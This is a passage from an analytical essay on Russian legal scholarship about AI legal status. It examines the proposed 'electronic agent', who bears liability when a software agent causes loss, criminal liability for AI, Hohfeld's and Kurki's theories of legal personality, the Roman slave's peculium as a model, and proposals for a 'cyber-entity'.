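An agent without assets cannot pay what it owes, and Filipova and Koroteev do not resolve this problem. The human's final responsibility could mean that the human pays from the start or only when the agent's money runs out.

If the human pays from the start, the agent needs no assets, and its "liability" is really the principal's. If the agent pays first, someone has to decide how much money it must hold. Suppose the furniture maker gives its agent 500,000 roubles, and the agent wrongly cancels an order, which costs the supplier 800,000. If the principal must cover any shortfall, the agent's money works as a deposit and the furniture maker pays the remaining 300,000. If not, the supplier loses 300,000, and companies have a reason to give risky work to poorly funded agents.

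Laptev found a similar problem with the robot-agent in the Grishin draft, which he discusses through a 2017 publication by Arkhipov and Naumov. He argues that if a robot has its own property and is responsible for its own obligations, it is not clear why its owner and holder should also be liable.

For the more distant future, Laptev considers robots that are full subjects of law and might even go bankrupt, after which the authorities could temporarily restrict their business activity. The creator would pay what the robot could not, unless the robot had acted in ways the creator could not reasonably have foreseen. This exception would bring back the responsibility gap, because the victim would again get nothing when the robot had no money and the creator was excused.

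### Criminal liability

Filipova describes four situations that criminal law has to deal with. A mistake in building an AI system may lead to a crime, someone may break into a system and alter it, or criminals may build one for their own purposes. In these three situations, the offender is a human. The fourth is more difficult, because a self-learning system itself decides to commit an act the law defines as a crime. Filipova concludes that AI can at present be only a tool or means of committing a crime.

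Russian criminal law cannot impose liability without fault, because Article 5 of the Criminal Code forbids punishing people for harm they caused innocently. The injured pedestrian may therefore receive compensation even though nobody has committed a crime. The same is true when a car's brakes fail and neither the driver nor the manufacturer was careless, so this is not necessarily a defect in the law.

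Some scholars Filipova cites want to go further. N. A. Lopashenko expects that the law may eventually need a "quasi-criminal" code with measures for blocking or destroying AI systems. Y. Hu argues that convicting a robot could express society's condemnation and ease the emotional harm to victims, provided the robot can make moral decisions and explain them. Hu would not release manufacturers or owners from their own liability.

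Punishment seems unlikely to work on a system that has nothing to lose. Zenin, Yapryntsev and Ivanova address this problem by setting conditions for holding even strong AI liable. The system would have to understand that it was causing harm, distinguish a violation of someone's rights from a case of necessity, and have values of its own that a penalty could threaten. The law would then have to specify who may impose the penalty. They would consider giving this power to a developer's management as well as to the state, which is odd because the developer may share the blame. They also concede that people would have to create the algorithms that gave a system such understanding and values, so at the present stage of technology a human is still behind whatever it does.

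## How do other Russian scholars answer the question?

Other scholars have cited Filipova and Koroteev's article, but nobody seems to have published a reply to it. Most Russian authors who write about the legal status of AI do not mention Filipova, though several of their arguments apply to the electronic agent.

### Who cites Filipova?

Aleksandr Rybin (2025), a postgraduate at the Higher School of Economics, cites the article twice in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law*. He credits Filipova and Koroteev with applying Mocanu's term "gradient" to proposals such as the electronic person, and accurately summarises their electronic agent. He counts them among those who think it inadvisable to give AI legal personality, which is fair, since a quasi-subject is not a full subject of law. He complains that scholars either force AI into an existing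 kind of subject or invent categories that do not always fit Russian legal tradition, though he doesn't criticise their proposal by name.

In *Legal Issues of the Artificial Intelligence Identification* (2024), Taliya Khabrieva, who directs the government's Institute of Legislation and Comparative Law, cites the article for a list of constitutional rights that AI systems might have, such as free speech, copyright and protection of their code. Filipova and Koroteev took this list from supporters of individual personality, a model they reject. A reader who knew only this citation could easily think they advocate those rights. When Khabrieva mentions electronic agents, she refers to the Grishin draft rather than the article.

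I. R. Begishev and K. L. Tomashevsky (2025), of Kazan Innovative University, review three books in *New studies on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*. Two are by Filipova, the 2025 textbook and a 2021 monograph on digital technology and labour law. The reviewers praise both. They call the object-or-subject question highly debatable and note that the textbook gives it special attention, but they do not assess the electronic agent.

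The reviewers mainly criticize the textbook for not making clear whether Filipova thinks the rules on AI belong to one branch of law or are spread across many, which principles she would base them on, or how she would settle responsibility when a "smart" robot causes harm. The last criticism is justified, because she lists five ways to allocate the loss and chooses none. The reviewers add, however, that she has returned to the subject in recent articles.

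### Does a subject of law need a will of its own?

Uvarkin, who runs a Moscow law firm, thinks a subject of law needs autonomy of will, an idea he takes largely from Kant. It means the ability to set one's own goals and rules, including the ability to disobey while knowing what will follow. An AI system's autonomy means only that it can work towards a goal without outside control. Uvarkin accepts that AI's computing and analytical abilities already exceed human ones, but he considers the debate about its cognitive abilities irrelevant.

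He illustrates this with two chatbots that Facebook set to negotiate with each other in 2017. They improved their tactics and invented their own language but kept negotiating, as their developers had intended. Uvarkin would have counted a refusal to negotiate as a sign of autonomy. This test is hard to apply because developers now train chatbots to refuse some requests. He could reply that such a refusal is also part of the assigned task, but then it is hard to see what behaviour a court could ever accept as autonomous.

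On a more practical level, Uvarkin sees nothing that an electronic agent could do that a company could not. A company's will always comes from human beings, who act through its governing bodies, and people can already use a company to set property aside and make it available to creditors. He writes that the only possible purpose of the new status would be to make the system itself liable, which would release the people who develop and operate it from liability.

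Filipova and Koroteev have a good answer to the point about liability, because they keep a human responsible for whatever the agent does. Uvarkin is criticising an agent that is a full subject with its own property, which is closer to Grishin's robot-agent. His point about companies is harder to answer. Suppose the furniture maker that uses software to buy timber sets up a subsidiary with 2 million roubles and has the software buy on the subsidiary's behalf. Suppliers then know whom to sue and how much money there is. When Filipova and Koroteev reject the collective model, they say that company law is too restrictive for AI systems. That objection doesn't apply to this example, because the software remains property and doesn't have to meet the requirements for a company.

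Existing law can also deal with trading robots. When investment advisers use them, the Bank of Russia treats them as computer programs. Such a program can turn a recommendation into an order to a broker without the client doing anything, and the order still counts as the client's.

### A test with five parts

Elena Ponomareva (2023), of Tyumen State University, agrees with Filipova and Koroteev that consciousness is the wrong criterion, but for a different reason. In *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that lawyers have no methods for studying consciousness or souls, and that nobody has ever asked whether a state or a company is self-aware. She proposes a purely legal test. A subject of law must be able to exercise rights and duties independently and to bear legal responsibility. It must also have a legal identity, such as a registered name, and a free legal will with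 interests of its own. A collective subject, such as a company, must have separate property and organisation as well. An entity that fails any part of the test cannot have legal personality, and she concludes that AI fails all of it.

Some of these failures prove little. AI systems have no registered name or property because the law has not given them any, and a company has neither before the state registers it. The test is also too strict, since a newborn would fail it. Ponomareva's case therefore depends mostly on her argument that a company has its own will, even though its governing bodies form it, while an AI system has no will separate from that of its developer, owner or user.

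Ponomareva's test gives only two results, so it does not rule out a status designed for things that fail it. According to Rybin, she herself included AI among the quasi-subjects of law in her 2019 dissertation. Filipova and Koroteev could accept her whole argument against full legal personality and still propose the electronic agent.

Ponomareva also worries that legal personality for AI would help guilty people escape responsibility. She prefers rules like those the government adopted in March 2022 for tests of driverless vehicles. Under these rules, a test driver must take over at once to prevent an accident, and escapes liability only if other road users were at fault. This approach works when somebody is sitting in the car, but it is less useful for software that signs contracts with no human present. Filipova and Koroteev would need to say which human has the final responsibility in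 such cases.

### Which copy is the agent?

Khabrieva thinks practice has settled the matter for the foreseeable future, because lawmakers treat AI as an object. She believes that people propose legal personality mainly to shift liability onto AI systems, and that keeping these systems as objects protects people and avoids adding new hybrid constructions to legal institutions that have developed over centuries. An electronic agent, which would be both an object and a quasi-subject, is such a hybrid.

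Filipova and Koroteev share this caution, which is one of their reasons for rejecting electronic persons. They chose the electronic agent because it would disrupt the law less. Khabrieva's analysis supports part of their proposal. She finds that Article 1225 of the Civil Code has a closed list of protected intellectual results and that AI is not on it, so the law protects only the components of an AI system that are on the list. Naming AI systems among the objects of civil rights, as Filipova and Koroteev suggest, would at least give the whole system a place in the Code.

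Khabrieva points out that copies of a self-learning system, unlike copies of a novel, may not stay identical. If the copies exchange what they learn, she suggests, they develop together and form a single object. If they are cut off from each other, they may develop differently, and lawyers have to decide whether they are still one object. The answer may depend on whether there is a limit to what the system can learn and whether all copies end up the same when they reach it. It is also unclear whether the law should protect the learning algorithm, the trained system or each of them separately.

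She raises this as a question about property, but it matters more for an electronic agent. Suppose the furniture maker registers one software agent to buy timber and runs copies of it at five warehouses. After six months of separate learning, one copy starts to accept prices the others would reject. If all five are the same agent, a purchase limit of 2 million roubles might apply to them together. If they are five agents, four have no registration. Filipova and Koroteev do not discuss this. They could tie each registration to a particular installation and principal, but the register would then have to record every new copy. Filipova's textbook reports a proposal to let an AI system occupy only one physical body at a time, but this would not help with software that has no body.

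### Taking legal personality apart

The gradient model assumes that lawmakers can divide legal personality into parts and grant only some of them. Semen Stepanov, then a postgraduate at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, examined that assumption in *Deconstruction of the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), two years before Filipova and Koroteev's article.

He starts with the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who argued in the 1910s that lawyers use words such as "right" inconsistently. Hohfeld distinguished several legal positions and matched each with its counterpart. A supplier who has delivered timber has a claim to be paid, and the buyer has a duty to pay. A buyer who is free to shop elsewhere has a liberty, and the supplier has "no-right" to stop the buyer from doing so.

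The remaining positions concern changes to legal relations. When the furniture maker offers to buy timber, the supplier gains a power to create a contract by accepting. The furniture maker is then under a liability, which here means that the supplier can change the furniture maker's legal position. Someone who cannot change another person's legal position has a disability, and the other person has an immunity.

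Hohfeld thought that only human beings could hold these positions, but his scheme does not require it, so one can ask which of them an AI system or an animal could hold. The answer depends on what it takes to have a right. On H. L. A. Hart's theory, the holder of a right must be able to choose whether someone else has to perform a duty. Small children can't do this, so the theory has trouble explaining why they have rights. The rival theory requires only that the duty serve the holder's interests. Stepanov objects that this may be too broad, because a constitutional duty to protect nature might then give rights to plants.

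The legal theorist Visa Kurki tried to solve these problems in 2019 by treating personality as a cluster of passive and active elements. The passive elements include protection from harm and the ability to benefit from a transaction, as when a baby inherits a flat. The active elements are the ability to be held responsible for wrongs and to perform legal acts. A sane adult has all of these elements, passive and active. Kurki calls a connected set of these positions a "legal platform".

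Kurki uses two scales for AI systems. One measures how far a system is liable for its own debts, and the other measures how far it acts in its own name. Each runs from not at all, through partly, to fully. Stepanov notices that the scale for debts resembles the Russian rules on minors. Parents are generally liable for harm caused by a child under fourteen. A child between fourteen and eighteen is personally liable, but the parents must cover what the child cannot pay, unless they prove they were not at fault.

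The electronic agent would be at the bottom of the second scale because it acts for a principal. Its place on the first scale depends on whose money is used first, which Filipova and Koroteev leave open. The agent is like a young child if the principal pays from the start, and more like a teenager if the agent's own money is used first and the principal covers the rest.

Stepanov values Kurki's scheme for analysing borderline cases but finds two faults in it. Almost every hard case ends in an appeal to context, and by the end of the book Kurki concedes that "Should X be a subject of law?" is the wrong question. The scheme also risks circularity, because it explains what a subject of law is through the idea of a legal platform, which must itself be explained through other basic legal concepts. In places, Stepanov says, Kurki simply declares a position active or passive.

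The first fault is a serious problem for the gradient model because, if personality means different things for different purposes, a judge learns very little from hearing an AI system called a quasi-subject. Only the list of its rights and duties matters. Filipova and Koroteev could answer that they are proposing legislation and do not need a general theory of personality, since a statute can set out what an electronic agent may do. That is reasonable, but it makes the missing list more important.

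### The Roman slave as a model

Rybin also looks for something between an object and a subject. He finds that AI fits no model of legal personality in current Russian legislation. The statutory definition describes AI as if it were an object, but one with abilities comparable to a human's. He doesn't think autonomy determines whether AI is a subject of law, since an adult under guardianship may depend entirely on a guardian and still be one.

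His solution is the quasi-subject, and his main example of how to regulate one is the Roman slave. Roman law treated slaves largely as property, but masters wanted them to run estates, businesses and ships. A master could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to manage. The slave could make deals with it, and creditors could sue the master, normally only up to the value of the fund. Slaves could also incur "natural" obligations, which creditors could not enforce in court, but anyone who paid such a debt could not demand the money back.

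Rybin cites Klaus Heine, who objects to the comparison with slaves because slaves were people with thoughts and feelings and could do far more than AI systems can do autonomously. Rybin replies that some systems already far exceed ordinary human skills. Others object that a reasoning being should never be treated as a thing. Rybin compares their demand for equal treatment to the medieval trials of animals, in which defence lawyers argued over whether the animals had been properly summoned.

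A larger difficulty is deciding who corresponds to the master. Rybin favours making the producer liable because producers control the technology more than users do, and he says this control matches the master's power over a slave. But the Roman master was the person who put the slave to work. In the timber example, that person is the furniture maker, not the company that wrote the software. Rybin also wants liability to depend on what a producer or user knew or should have known, which would bring back the responsibility gap whenever nobody could have foreseen the harm.

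Filipova and Koroteev's agency model is clearer here, because the principal is the person for whom the agent acts. But they need to answer Rybin's question of who acts and bears responsibility in an AI system's place if the law limits its legal personality.

### Would a "quasi-object" be any different?

The English abstract of Rybin's article gives "quasi-object" as the best concept for AI, but the Russian text uses *квазисубъект*, "quasi-subject", throughout, as do the English keywords. "Quasi-object" is almost certainly a translation error, so Rybin and Filipova use the same term.

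Even if he had meant a quasi-object, the name alone would rarely change the outcome of a case. V. N. Durdenevsky, whose 1918 work Rybin draws on, described slaves, animals and children as in a half-subject or half-object position and used the term "reduced subject" for all of them. The outcome usually depends on who is bound by a contract and who pays. Under either name, lawmakers could limit a creditor's claim to the agent's fund, as the Roman rule normally did, or make the principal cover any shortfall.

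The name might matter in cases the statute doesn't cover. Suppose the statute lets an electronic agent buy timber but has no rule on complaints about defective deliveries, and the agent sends one. A judge who regards the agent as an object would probably ask whether its owner had complained, while a judge who regards it as a quasi-subject might more readily treat the message as coming from a representative. Filipova and Koroteev class the electronic agent as an object and also call it a quasi-subject, so a court could argue for either approach. The statute could remove the doubt by providing that the agent's messages count as the principal's.

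### A new kind of person

The boldest proposal is in *Law nature of artificial intelligence* (Skorobogatov and Krasnov, 2023), which appeared shortly before Filipova and Koroteev's article. Skorobogatov and Krasnov want the law to recognise a third type of subject besides human beings and organisations. They call it a "cyber-face" in the abstract and a "cyber-entity" in the article. "Cyber-face" is probably a literal translation, since the Russian word *лицо* means both "face" and "person".

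They classify AI systems by function. A system that only processes or reproduces information is an object, while one that generates information and takes part in communication comes close to being a subject. A cyber-entity could act independently or represent a person or company, so it could do everything an electronic agent does. It would have to pass through stages of development, as a child does, rather than gain legal recognition as soon as it was built. There would also be a system for insuring against the harm it might cause.

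This division is more definite than Filipova and Koroteev's "functional differences", but its criteria are very easy to meet, since any chatbot that writes a letter generates information and communicates. The formal definition is much stricter. It requires a cyber-entity to understand what it is doing, realise that its actions may be socially dangerous and be able to control them, which closely resembles the test of sanity in Russian criminal law. Most systems that met the criteria of the division would have trouble proving that they also met this definition.

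Skorobogatov and Krasnov would probably find the electronic agent too modest. They expect AI to move from object to subject of law, as slaves once did, and want lawyers to give up the idea that law must centre on human beings. They suggest that AI may in some cases be morally superior to humans, because it has no bodily needs to satisfy by immoral means. Filipova, by contrast, treats the priority of human beings as the reason to refuse robots legal personality in her 2024 article. She and Koroteev can also reply that a system which represents a company needs only the powers for that job, and that lawmakers can grant those powers without deciding whether the system understands what it is doing.
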